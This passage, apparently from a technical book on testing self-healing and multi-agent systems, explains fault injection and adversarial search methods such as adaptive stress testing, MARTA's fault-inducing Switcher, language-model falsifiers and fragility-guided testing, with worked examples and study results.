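A self-healing system is most vulnerable while it recovers, and random injection seldom hits that period. Suppose each repair in the ambulance service includes 20 seconds in which the restarted replica copies data from another one. In normal operation, another replica crashes during those 20 seconds in only about one repair in 4,500, or once in ten years. A tester who injects a second crash at a random moment in the hour-long repair will hit the copying once in 180 attempts. But a program that waits for the copying to start and then crashes the replica supplying the data will hit it every time.

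The Kafka failure shows why testers should inject the next fault after the system has reacted to the first. The network fault did no harm by itself, and the leader's crash would have done none if the other machines had still been on the list. The crash destroyed the write because Kafka had already adapted to the network fault by requiring only one copy.

Jarmak recommends that testers first state what a recovery procedure should guarantee and then interrupt it during the interval the guarantee covers. For software agents that carry out tasks, the monograph lists five points at which to kill the agent, from before the work starts to after the system has recorded it as complete.

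A crash is most awkward to recover from when it happens after an agent has acted on the outside world but before it has recorded the action. If a dispatch agent sends an ambulance and crashes before recording it, its replacement finds an unfinished task and may send a second ambulance. To prevent this, the agent can record its intention and an identification number before it acts. The replacement then repeats the request with the same number, and the ambulance station recognises it as a repeat. A tester can check this by killing the agent after it sends the request but before it records having done so, then confirming that only one ambulance was sent.

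Testers should also inject faults into repair agents and safety functions. If they crash only replicas, every experiment depends on the agents working. Disabling a repair agent and then crashing the replica it repairs would show whether anyone notices that the repair never starts.

### What injection cannot find

An injection experiment can only test the faults its designers choose to include. Ganesan and colleagues found the misdirected data in Redis because they had included single-bit errors. They left out simultaneous faults on several machines, so their results cannot show how the systems handle those.

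Testers also learn little from experiments alone about how often a failure will happen. To estimate that, they need to know how often the injected faults occur in service and whether they tend to occur together.

A more basic limit is that some failures can happen without a component fault, as when two repair agents restart their replicas at the same time. Injecting delays can sometimes expose these failures, but the tester has to delay the right agent by the right amount at the right step, and there are even more possible delays than possible crashes.

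Injection can also imitate the effect of a design flaw without revealing the flaw. Jha and colleagues discuss a fatal Tesla crash in which the software recognised a vehicle too late after the car between them changed lanes. DriveFI can produce a similar crash by making an obstacle disappear from the software's view. This shows that late recognition is dangerous at such a moment, but not that the software would recognise the vehicle late when all its parts are working.

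The same problem arises with learned policies. Two warehouse robots that have each learned to wait when another robot is close may block an emergency exit because each is waiting for the other. Since their sensors, motors and programs all work as intended, a tester has to find this failure by varying where the robots and people go, rather than by injecting faults.

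## How can an adversary be trained to drive a system into failure?

Moving people and robots at random would seldom produce a failure like the two warehouse robots' blocked exit, so testers can train a second program, an adversary, to cause failures in simulation. The adversary controls the people, the weather or the sensor noise, and earns a reward when the system fails. It adjusts its choices after each run, so later runs tend to come closer to failure than random ones would.

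### The most likely path to failure

The best-known form of this idea is adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015 to test aircraft software. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full. The method treats the simulator as a black box, so the adversary needs no access to the code of the system under test. After each step, the simulator only has to return how likely the latest disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run came to one.

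A disturbance is any random influence on the system, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or another driver's decision to brake. The tester supplies a model of how likely each disturbance is, based on data or expert judgement. An ordinary simulation draws disturbances from this model at random, but in adaptive stress testing the adversary chooses them, and the tested system responds as it normally would.

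The aim is to find the most likely path to a failure. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and *s*ₜ is the state at that step, the adversary looks for the run that ends in a failure and has the largest product

*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × …

Likelihood matters because making a system fail is often too easy. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid that crash, so developers learn nothing from finding it.

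### A reward with three parts

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, express this aim as a reward. In its basic form, the total reward for a run is

the sum of log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) over all steps, minus (α + β*d*) if the run ends without a failure.

Here α is a large fixed penalty, *d* measures how far the run stayed from failure, and β sets the weight of that distance. The sum uses logarithms because reinforcement learning adds up rewards, and adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

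Suppose that the two robots fail if they block the exit for 30 seconds, and that the adversary controls a person walking nearby. It makes ten choices per run. At each one, a real person would walk on with probability 0.90, stop with probability 0.09 or turn back with probability 0.01. Let *d* be the number of seconds by which the blockage falls short of 30, with α = 100 and β = 1. Four runs might then score as follows:

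| Run | What the person does | Exit blocked for | Sum of logarithms | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops three times | 30 seconds | −8.0 | 0 | −8.0 |
| B | Turns back three times | 30 seconds | −14.6 | 0 | −14.6 |
| C | Stops once | 10 seconds | −3.4 | −120 | −123.4 |
| D | Always walks on | 0 seconds | −1.1 | −130 | −131.1 |

Runs A and B both end in failure, but A scores higher because it is 729 times as likely. Without the logarithms they would tie, and the adversary might settle on B, which hardly ever happens.

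Before the adversary finds a failure, the closeness term makes C score higher than D, so the adversary learns that stopping the person helps. Without it, C would score −103.4 and D −101.1, so the adversary would learn to leave the person alone. The fixed penalty also has to be large enough to keep D's score below those of the failures. If it were only 5 and there were no closeness term, D would score −6.1, more than either failure.

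Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This holds only if the search has found the most likely path. The bound applies to single paths, not to the total chance of failure, which may be the sum of a great many paths and needs a separate estimate.

### Tree search and neural networks

The adversary cannot try every possible run, so Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. Their simulator's internal state was hidden, so they let the adversary choose random seeds, the numbers that determine which "random" values a computer draws. The adversary cannot predict a seed's effect, but the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run.

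The search builds a tree in which each branch is a seed, and repeats these steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the run, it follows the most promising branch at each point. The score of a branch is *Q* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*), where *Q* is the average reward of earlier runs through that branch, *N* is the number of visits to the point, *n* is the number of times the search has taken the branch, and *c* sets how much it explores.
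2. From time to time it adds a new seed instead. With the settings in the study, a point has about 25 branches after 100 visits.
3. When it reaches a point it has not visited before, it picks the remaining seeds at random until the run ends.
4. It uses the run's total reward to update the averages along the path.

The second part of the branch score is large for branches the search has rarely tried, so the search returns to a branch whose first few runs were unlucky. The program also stores the best run it has found, which developers can replay exactly with the same seeds.

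The alternative to tree search is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses each disturbance based on the current situation. Training the network may take many runs, but it can often then be used in similar situations without further training, whereas a tree search has to begin again for each new starting situation.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. They were part of the team checking it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, but took five seconds to react to the first and three to react to later ones. The adversary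 controlled how the pilots flew the rest of the time.

Lee and colleagues' tree search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Monte Carlo testing, given the same computing time, found none. The encounters started in positions likely to cause trouble and the adversary then made them worse, so the 18% doesn't measure risk in the air. A later prototype had a near-collision in about 1 in 5,700 of almost six million randomly drawn encounters.

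Most of the near-collisions needed several things to go wrong together. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude while the pilot was still reacting, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. The system reversed its instruction, but too late for the pilot to respond.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The starting positions came from a different model than those for two aircraft, so this does not show that three aircraft are more dangerous than two. In some of the near-collisions, coordination failed. The systems coordinate in pairs which aircraft will climb and which will descend, so an aircraft between two others can receive conflicting messages. Normally, that aircraft stays level while the others fly around it. In these encounters, however, all three aircraft received conflicting messages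 and the same instruction. They drew closer without gaining vertical separation, although each system had followed its rules. The developers already knew of this problem, which suggests that the search can find failures that experts consider real.

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulations side by side with the same seeds and rewards the adversary when the new system fails and the old one stays safe. They compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by searching from 2,700 starting positions and keeping the ten best runs from each. In 28 of these 27,000 runs, only ACAS X had a near-collision. When they swapped the two systems' roles, they found 39 runs in which only TCAS had one.

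ACAS X is safer overall, but it warns pilots later to avoid unnecessary alerts, and this sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. In one of the TCAS failures, two aircraft crossed in altitude three times. The pilots responded late, so they carried out each instruction after the situation had changed. Repair agents that act on outdated information can get into the same kind of cycle. The differential method would be a natural way to check whether a new version of an agent introduces a failure that the old one avoided.

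### Several tested agents and several adversaries

Several adversaries together can cause a failure too easily. If three cars all try to hit the tested car, they will succeed, but the developers will learn little. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) therefore also gives each adversarial car a personal reward, such as one for reaching its destination safely and quickly. A car that rams the tested car loses this reward, so the adversaries have an incentive to cause failures while driving normally.

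It can also be hard to tell which adversary caused a failure. Wachi's method reruns the simulation with the tested car and one adversary at a time. If no single adversary can cause the failure, it tries pairs and then larger groups. With ten adversaries, this takes 10 reruns for single adversaries, 45 for pairs and 120 for triples. The smallest groups it finds are much like the minimal cut sets of the ambulance service.

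Wachi tested only one car. Guo, Brittain and Wei extended adaptive stress testing to many tested agents at once in their 2023 paper, *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*. They simulated 30 aircraft on two crossing routes. Most used a learned policy that adjusts their speed to keep them apart, while one, two or five were adversaries. Every 12 seconds, each adversary could slow down, speed up or keep its speed. It earned the full reward for coming within three nautical miles of another aircraft, which counted as a conflict, and a partial reward for coming within ten.

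All the adversaries learned through one shared neural network, which encouraged them to work together. Guo and colleagues also assigned the adversary roles at random in every training run. Otherwise the network might have learned a trick that works only when, say, the adversary flies behind the tested aircraft. They compared the trained adversaries with adversaries that acted at random:

| Adversaries among the 30 aircraft | Aircraft in conflict per run, trained | Aircraft in conflict per run, random | Conflicts between tested aircraft only, trained | Conflicts between tested aircraft only, random |
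|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Training helped a good deal with one or two adversaries, but hardly at all with five, because five aircraft that change speed at random already cause plenty of conflicts. The last two columns, which are the most interesting for a multi-agent system, count aircraft that came into conflict with each other even though the tested policy controlled both. This can happen when one of them avoids an adversary and gets in the way of the other. These knock-on failures were fairly rare in every setting.

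Guo and colleagues call their framework "hybrid" because it can also change the environment. One part leaves all 30 aircraft under the tested policy and varies the permitted speeds before each run. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the number of conflicts from earlier results and next tries a setting where the prediction is high or very uncertain. The worst pair of speed limits it found put 5.4 aircraft in conflict, against 2.6 for randomly chosen limits. The hybrid search set the minimum speed and the number of adversaries, and also controlled the adversaries. It put 7.0 aircraft in conflict, against 4.8 for random choices, but repeatedly got stuck on settings that were better than similar ones without being the best overall.

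The adversaries' reward depended only on closeness, not on likelihood, so the results show how the policy copes with hostile neighbours but not which failures to expect in normal traffic. Because the only comparison was with random choices, we can't tell whether another search method would have done better.

### Testing a commercial self-driving truck

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods mostly on simple driving programs that fail often. Warner, Eddy and colleagues at Stanford University and Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer, tested a commercial trucking system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck on a motorway, and the adversary shifts where the truck perceives the car to be. A simple driving model often used in research crashed in 40% of random runs,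 while the commercial system did not crash in any of 2,000.

Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data, and it is best known for generating images. Here the examples are sequences of sensor errors. The method begins with 500 random sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to another vehicle, trains the model on them, generates new sequences and repeats the process. Each method had 1,000 runs for training before the evaluation:

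| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of the sensor errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | 2,000 | None | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 95% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Both methods found failures that Monte Carlo testing had missed. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 670, so the results are consistent.

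Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but they required much less likely errors. A difference of 1,379 in log-likelihood is a factor of about 10^599. Some of this gap may arise because the log-likelihood is summed only until the collision, which can come earlier or later. Even so, adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure, and it clearly did not do so here.

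The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. In shorter trials, Warner and colleagues varied the fixed penalty for runs without a collision. Raising it from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of runs that ended in a collision from 45% to 96%, but lowered the average log-likelihood from −2,465 to −5,360. A tester who wants likely failures therefore has to accept more runs without any. Collisions did not rise steadily with the penalty, however, and the 5,000 used in the main experiment led to fewer of them than 1,000 did.

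The trained adversary also worked in slightly different situations. When the car cut in five metres closer or five metres further away, all 100 runs in each case ended in a collision.

### A Switcher that pays for each fault

An adversary can also control faults in the agents themselves. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes MARTA, a method that adds two learning programs to a team of cooperating agents. At each step, the Switcher determines whether an agent malfunctions and, if so, which one. The Adversary then controls the faulty agent, while the others follow their own policies. The faulty behaviour can be random or as harmful as possible.

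The Switcher gains whatever the team loses, but pays a fixed cost for every fault. If the team receives reward *r* in a step, the Switcher receives

−*r* − *c* if it causes a fault, and −*r* if it does not.

Suppose we trained a Switcher on the ambulance service. Crashing a replica while the other four are healthy doesn't harm callers, so the Switcher would incur the penalty *c* and gain nothing from that crash by itself. Crashing one while two others are down stops the service. The Switcher should therefore learn to save its faults for when two replicas are already down, or to use several faults to cause an outage if the reward for it exceeds their total penalty.

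The penalty for introducing faults also affects what the team learns. An adversary that interferes at every step tends to make agents overcautious, because they prepare for constant trouble. A higher penalty limits the faults to the moments when they do most harm. Another version of MARTA instead limits the Switcher to a fixed number of faults.

In Traffic Junction, one of the test environments, cars on a small grid have to cross intersections without colliding. The Switcher concentrated its faults at the intersections and at the points where cars enter or leave. Mguni and colleagues explain in their conference slides that a fault in these places can spread and disrupt the coordination of other cars later.

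They combined MARTA with QMIX and VDN, two standard methods for training teams of agents on a shared reward, and compared the scores of the resulting teams when agents malfunctioned. Scores in Traffic Junction are negative, so a score closer to zero is better:

| Training method | Score without MARTA | Score with MARTA | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11% |
| VDN | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 | 38% |

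The ± figures show how much the score varied between three training runs. The improvement with VDN is large compared with this variation, but the improvement with QMIX is not, and three runs are too few to be sure of it. MARTA also slowed early learning with QMIX. In other environments, the improvement ranged from 3% to 117%. In a pursuit game, a Switcher that had learned when to cause faults produced a much better team than one that caused them at random, so the timing of the faults matters.

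Mguni and colleagues present MARTA as a way to train robust agents and distinguish it from methods for diagnosing weaknesses. But the Switcher's choices show where the team is fragile, and a tester could inject faults there first. The team is still learning when the Switcher makes these choices, so its weak points may have changed by the end of training. To examine a finished system, a tester could keep the agents' policies fixed and train only the Switcher and the Adversary. However, the Switcher incurs the same penalty for every fault, so it may favour one that is rare in practice.

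### Language models as searchers

The adversaries described so far start without information about what the disturbances mean. A language model may have learned that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses this knowledge for falsification, which means searching for an input that makes a simulated machine break a written requirement.

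One requirement is that a car must stay at or below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. The safety margin is 120 minus the highest speed in that period, so a negative margin means the car has broken the requirement. The language model receives the requirement, the names of the controls, the results of its last ten attempts and the moment when each attempt came closest to a violation. It then proposes settings for the throttle and brake. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6, a margin of 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which breaks the requirement.

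Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested their program on 21 requirements from a 2025 competition and compared it with the competition's published results. Each tool ran ten times per requirement. The other tools could use up to 1,500 simulations per run, but the language model could use only 100, to save money. A tool ranked higher if more of its runs succeeded, and ties went to the tool that needed fewer simulations. The language model came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements, and on six of them its very first simulation succeeded in every run. On four it never found a violation. These examples show how uneven the results were:

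| Requirement | Language model | Best competing tool | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed (AT1) | 10 of 10 runs, 1 simulation | 10 of 10, 4.8 simulations | 0 of 10 |
| Neural-network controller (NNx) | 10 of 10, 1 simulation | 10 of 10, 192.3 simulations | 0 of 10 |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 1 of 10, 97 simulations | 10 of 10, 2 simulations | 10 of 10, 38.6 simulations |
| Gear changes (AT51) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 8.7 simulations | 1 of 10, 923 simulations |

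The language model did very well when the names of the controls suggested the answer, as with the throttle. But it did worse than random sampling on the requirement labelled NN, so replacing the older tools with it would be unwise. The benchmarks are also public, so the model may have been trained on them, which would make its first guesses look better than they would on a new system.

In *Triggering the Inevitable*, a Princeton senior thesis, Girma (2026) studied failures of simulated robots that can be as rare as one in 10^8 trajectories. A tester who ran the simulation at random would need about 300 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one that rare. Girma gave a language-model agent the environment's documentation and a description of the failure, and let it run code and learn from the results. Once the agent had worked out a method, it caused the failure on its first trajectory in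 all three environments, for each of 15 random seeds.

In Girma's comparison, the agent did as well as an "Oracle" that could read the internal code. A language model that received the same description as the agent but could not experiment never caused the failure in one environment, which involved a conveyor belt and depended on timing. This suggests that the agent succeeded because it could experiment, not only because it understood the task.

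The average of one trajectory excludes the work of developing the method. More importantly, the agent was given the failure to look for. The thesis shows that an agent can reach a rare failure that someone has already described, which would help testers reproduce an incident or check a suspected weakness. It does not show that an agent would find a failure nobody had thought of. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' study, the language model was also given the requirement it had to break. Its score did not include probabilities, so it did not favor likely violations over unlikely ones.

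### Implausible failures

A fair objection to adversarial testing is that it finds failures that would never happen. An adversary that searches for weaknesses in a system will also exploit mistakes in the simulator. Lee and colleagues describe near-collisions in which a pilot first did the opposite of what the system instructed, or suddenly dived towards another aircraft. They consider such behaviour even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an early warning of nearby traffic and the simulator left out the effect of that warning.

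Fixing an implausible failure can do harm. ACAS X could guard against sudden dives by intervening earlier, but it would give pilots more unnecessary alerts. Developers therefore have to judge whether each failure is likely enough to justify a change. In the trucking study, diffusion-based sampling found nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classed four of them as unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough. The other five pointed to weaknesses in the planning software.

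The likelihood term reduces this problem only as far as the model of disturbances is accurate. Warner and colleagues based their model on the accuracy required of a sensor rather than measuring the errors of real sensors, and argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe. They did not examine how well the simulated failures carry over to real trucks.

The model can also assign a tiny likelihood to a plausible failure. Both studies score the disturbance at each step as if it did not depend on earlier ones, so a hundred errors in a row to the left are about as likely as a hundred heads in a row. But a common cause, such as a sensor mounted slightly crooked, would produce exactly that pattern. Before dismissing a failure as too unlikely, a tester should check whether one fault could explain the whole sequence. The tester can also add such faults to the model as separate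 disturbances with their own probabilities.

### The same failure again and again

An adversary may also keep finding the same failure. Once it has learned one way to earn a high reward, training gives it little incentive to find another. Koren and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing can settle on such a local solution, and it did so in the trucking study. Warner and colleagues analysed 300 of that study's collisions with principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding shared patterns, and found only three groups. Counting the collisions as 300 separate failures would greatly overstate what the testing had revealed.

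The researchers reconstructed a typical sequence of errors for each group and replayed it. Each sequence caused a collision in every scenario they tried, so developers could study three examples instead of 300. The sequences also showed that the adversary had added rightward errors that did not help cause the collision, which made its failures less likely than they needed to be.

Testers can find more varied failures by starting the search from many situations, as Lee and colleagues did, or by rewarding runs that differ from earlier ones. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied failures because it learns a range of dangerous sequences instead of a single strategy. It cost over 20 times as much per collision, at 52 cents, but that is still cheap for a failure that 26 hours of random simulation had not produced.

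An adversary's tendency to repeat one strategy matters less if developers fix each failure and then train the adversary again, because the old strategy will no longer earn the reward. This works best when the repair removes the underlying weakness. If the repair only blocks the sequence the adversary used, the next search is likely to find a slight variation.

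## Which signals show that a test is close to a failure?

Adaptive stress testing rewards its adversary for coming close to a failure, so it needs a measure of closeness. Masking makes closeness hard to measure in a self-healing system. If a search scores each run of the ambulance service by the answers callers get, a run with two crashed replicas scores no better than a run with none, so the score doesn't guide the search toward crashing a third.

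A good signal can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that one particular combination of three faults makes the system with 40 places to inject a fault fail. Without a signal, a tester may have to try all 9,880 combinations of three. If each of the three faults raises some measurement even when it occurs alone, the tester can try the 40 single faults, keep one that raises the measurement, add each of the other 39 to it, and then do the same with the remaining 38. This takes at most 117 tests, or about two hours instead of a week.

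A measure of how close a test is to a failure gives the search a gradient to follow. Researchers have derived this measure from written requirements, the failures of weaker agents, people's judgement of danger and the agents' own expectations.

### Fragility: how close a requirement is to breaking

In *Testing Self-Healing Cyber-Physical Systems under Uncertainty*, Ma, Ali and colleagues (2018) developed a signal specifically for self-healing machines. One of their examples is ArduCopter, an open-source program that flies drones. If poor steering brings the drone too close to another aircraft, ArduCopter changes its speed and direction until the danger has passed, then returns to its previous flight mode.

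The tester first builds an executable test model of the expected behaviour. The model consists of states, such as "hovering" and "avoiding", and operations that move the system from one state to another. Some operations are ordinary commands, like raising the throttle, and others inject a fault, like making a simulated aircraft approach from behind. Each state has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that state. For example, while the drone is avoiding another aircraft, the distance between them must stay above 10 metres.

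A program runs the model alongside the drone's real software, which flies a simulated drone. The invariants serve as the test oracle. The program keeps checking the software's readings against the invariant of the current state, and if the invariant is false, the test has found a fault.

They also supply the signal. The fragility of a state *s* is

*F*(*s*) = 1 − dis(not *o*),

where *o* is the state's invariant and dis is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the opposite of the invariant is from being true. If the other aircraft is *x* metres away and *x* is more than 10, this distance is (*x* − 9)/(*x* − 8). At 15 metres it is 6/7, so the fragility is 0.14. At 11 metres the fragility is 0.33, and at 10 metres or less it is 1.

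We can apply the same formula to the ambulance service, with the invariant "more than two replicas are working". The fragility is 0.20 with five working replicas, 0.25 with four, 0.33 with three and 1 with two. It rises with each crash, although callers notice nothing until the third. (The same count could mark the levels in importance splitting, a way to estimate a failure's probability.)

### One algorithm for operations, another for errors

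Some faults appear only when particular operations coincide with particular sensor errors. In ArduCopter, for example, if another aircraft approaches at a certain angle while the drone is flying forward and to the left, the drone has to reverse its orientation. This takes longer than other manoeuvres, and inaccurate sensor readings during that time can lead to a collision. To find this fault, a tester has to make the aircraft appear when the drone is in the right state and flying in one of a few directions, and choose suitable errors for sensors that the software reads 400 times a second.

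Ma and colleagues divide this search between two algorithms. The first, Fragility-Oriented Testing (FOT), chooses the operations. It learns a value *T* for each transition from one state to the next:

*T*(transition) = the larger of *F*(next state) and γ × the highest *T* among the transitions that can follow.

The discount γ is 0.99, so a fragile state counts for slightly less if it takes more steps to reach. Every *T* starts at 1, which makes the algorithm more likely to try each transition at least once. After each step, the algorithm measures the fragility and updates *T* for the transition it just used. Because sensor errors make the fragility vary between runs, it uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. It then picks the next transition at random, with probability proportional to exp(*T*/0.2), so a transition with a value of 0.9 is about seven times as likely to be picked as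 one with a value of 0.5.

The second algorithm, Uncertainty Policy Optimization (UPO), keeps the best sequence of operations fixed and searches for the errors. A neural network takes the current values of all the system's variables and outputs a value for each of eight errors, such as a GPS position error of up to 2.5 metres. The program adds random variation to these values. Whenever a run reaches a higher fragility than any earlier run, the algorithm adjusts the network to make that run's errors more likely.

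If a run reveals a fault, FOT sets aside the transitions connected to the faulty state and looks for another sequence. If many runs reveal nothing, the program lowers the fragility it has recorded for the states along the path, so that FOT will try elsewhere. UPO keeps each error within the range in the sensor's specification but, unlike adaptive stress testing, does not favour likely sequences of errors over unlikely ones.

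### Results on nine self-healing behaviours

The researchers tested nine behaviours of three programs, which control a drone, a plane and a ground vehicle. They compared FOT with an algorithm that tries to use every transition equally often, and UPO with random errors. Each of the four combinations had 72, 144 or 216 hours, enough for about 500, 1,000 or 1,500 runs. With the errors at their specified ranges, the combinations found these average shares of the known faults:

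| Choice of operations | Choice of errors | 72 hours | 144 hours | 216 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By fragility (FOT) | Learned (UPO) | 43% | 75% | 85% |
| By fragility (FOT) | Random | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| By coverage | Learned (UPO) | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| By coverage | Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither algorithm achieved much without the other, which fits the idea that these faults need both the right operations and the right errors.

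The researchers also tested error ranges 20% narrower and 20% wider, for 81 cases in all. According to the paper, FOT with UPO was significantly better than each alternative in 73 of them, though the published p-values support only 72. In the paper's summary, this combination found over 70% of the faults and the others found at most 17%. Those figures are averages over the nine behaviours, and the 70% applies only to the two longer time budgets. With 72 hours, the combination found 19% to 49%, depending on the error range. For individual behaviours, FOT with random errors sometimes found as many as half of the faults.

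The percentages also cover only faults that at least one of the methods found, and nobody knows how many they all missed. The counts behind the percentages are small. Even in the best setting, FOT with UPO found an average of 2.1 faults per behaviour. Both random errors and even coverage are fairly weak baselines, and an adversary trained on the same fragility signal would have been a harder test.

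Building the model takes the most effort in this method. The models in the study had between 36 and 79 states and up to 440 transitions, and somebody had to write the invariants. A signal built from the invariants can only warn of dangers they describe. For example, the number of working replicas doesn't show that two agents are about to corrupt their shared record. To detect that, the tester would also need an invariant about the time between updates.

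Fragility-oriented testing dates from 2017 and 2018. The newer methods below test learned policies, which usually have no such model, so they use signals from the agents' training, past runs or neural networks.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proposes using an agent's own history to predict its failures. One agent was trained for 300,000 runs to keep a simulated human body standing. After training, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. Another 300,000 runs would therefore produce only about three falls, far too few to teach a neural network which starting positions are dangerous.

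However, the agent fell much more often early in its training. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on records from that period. Each record contained the starting position, the stage of training and whether the agent fell. The network could then estimate the finished agent's chance of falling from any position. To find a failure, the tester draws many starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest estimate, and repeats this with new positions until the agent falls.

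The researchers also tried the method on a simulated racing car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure. For each task, they tested five trained agents and reported the median:

| Task | Runs to find a failure at random | Runs with the predictor | Typical reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The time saved was smaller because the predictor had to be trained. Including that training, the search for a fall took about an hour and a quarter instead of 77 hours.

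The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues explain this with a simple case in which the chance of failure is a product,

*f*(*x*, θ) = *g*(*x*) × *h*(θ),

where *g* measures how difficult the starting situation *x* is and *h* how prone the agent θ is to fail. If a weak agent fails 100 times as often as the finished one, the network can learn *g* about 100 times as fast. It may badly misjudge how reliable the finished agent is, but this does not affect the search, which only needs to know which situations are the most difficult.

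The failures seen during training must be related to those of the finished agent, but need not be identical. The researchers also tried restarting the finished agent from the exact positions in which it had failed during training. For the standing task, this method took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to cope with all of those positions.

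A tester could weaken a self-healing system's repairs. If each repair in the ambulance service took ten hours instead of one, the service would first lose its majority after about 630 hours on average instead of 35,600. The tester would collect examples of failure about 57 times as fast, and many would also be useful for testing the original service, because having two replicas down is dangerous in both versions. But weakening the wrong part would remove the failure that the tester wants to find. If the agents never restarted anything, the tester would see many outages but would never discover that two agents can restart working replicas at the same moment.

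*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a later tool, Indago, that also trains a predictor on failures from an agent's training and then uses that predictor to guide a search.

### When a critical state is not a dangerous one

Many learned agents estimate how much reward they will collect. A Q-value is an agent's estimate of its total reward if it takes a particular action now and the best available actions afterwards. Under one definition, a state is critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a set threshold. A wrong action in such a state would lose a lot of reward, so it seems a promising place to disrupt the agent.

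Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, argue that this measure can be misleading. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, with cars on both sides. Keeping its speed has a Q-value of 10, and accelerating, braking, changing lanes left and changing lanes right each have a Q-value of −5. The best action is 12 above the average of −2, so the state counts as critical although nothing is wrong. Just before an unavoidable crash, all five actions might have a Q-value of about −100. The difference is then close to zero, so this more dangerous state does not count as critical.

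The researchers therefore asked people to label states as dangerous or safe and trained a neural network on the labels. Adaptive stress testing normally rewards likely disturbances, but they replaced this part of the reward with the network's estimate of danger. When the network's estimate was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the car ahead. The adversary controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car on a motorway.

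To compare the resulting crashes, the researchers measured what share of each run broke a published set of safe-driving rules. With the Q-value measure, this share was only slightly higher than with a reward based on distance alone. With the human labels, the median share rose from 21% to 32% in one of two starting situations. The increase means that the driving before the crashes was more dangerous, not that the search found more crashes.

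People can label a motorway scene because they can see the danger, but they would find it much harder to label a moment in a self-healing system when every caller is getting the right answer and the risk comes from a stale count held by two repair agents.

### Disturbing a team at its weak moments

In a system with several agents, each agent may behave in a familiar way while the combination is new. For example, two warehouse robots may each have waited for other robots hundreds of times, but never for each other at the emergency exit. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that tested ArduCopter) presents MASTest, a method that looks for runs in which single agents or the whole team behave differently from before.

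MASTest also changes the agents' actions in critical states, because seeking variety alone would use many runs on new but harmless behavior. *FairTest* (2026) describes these states as the ones in which earlier runs often went wrong. The signal therefore comes from past failures, and the method adapts as it collects more of them.

MASTest found between 50% and 500% more failure patterns than the methods it was compared with, in tests on a navigation task for cooperating agents and on the computer game StarCraft II. The failures it found also differed more from one another. Large percentage gains are easier when the baseline is low, since finding six patterns instead of one is already an increase of 500%.

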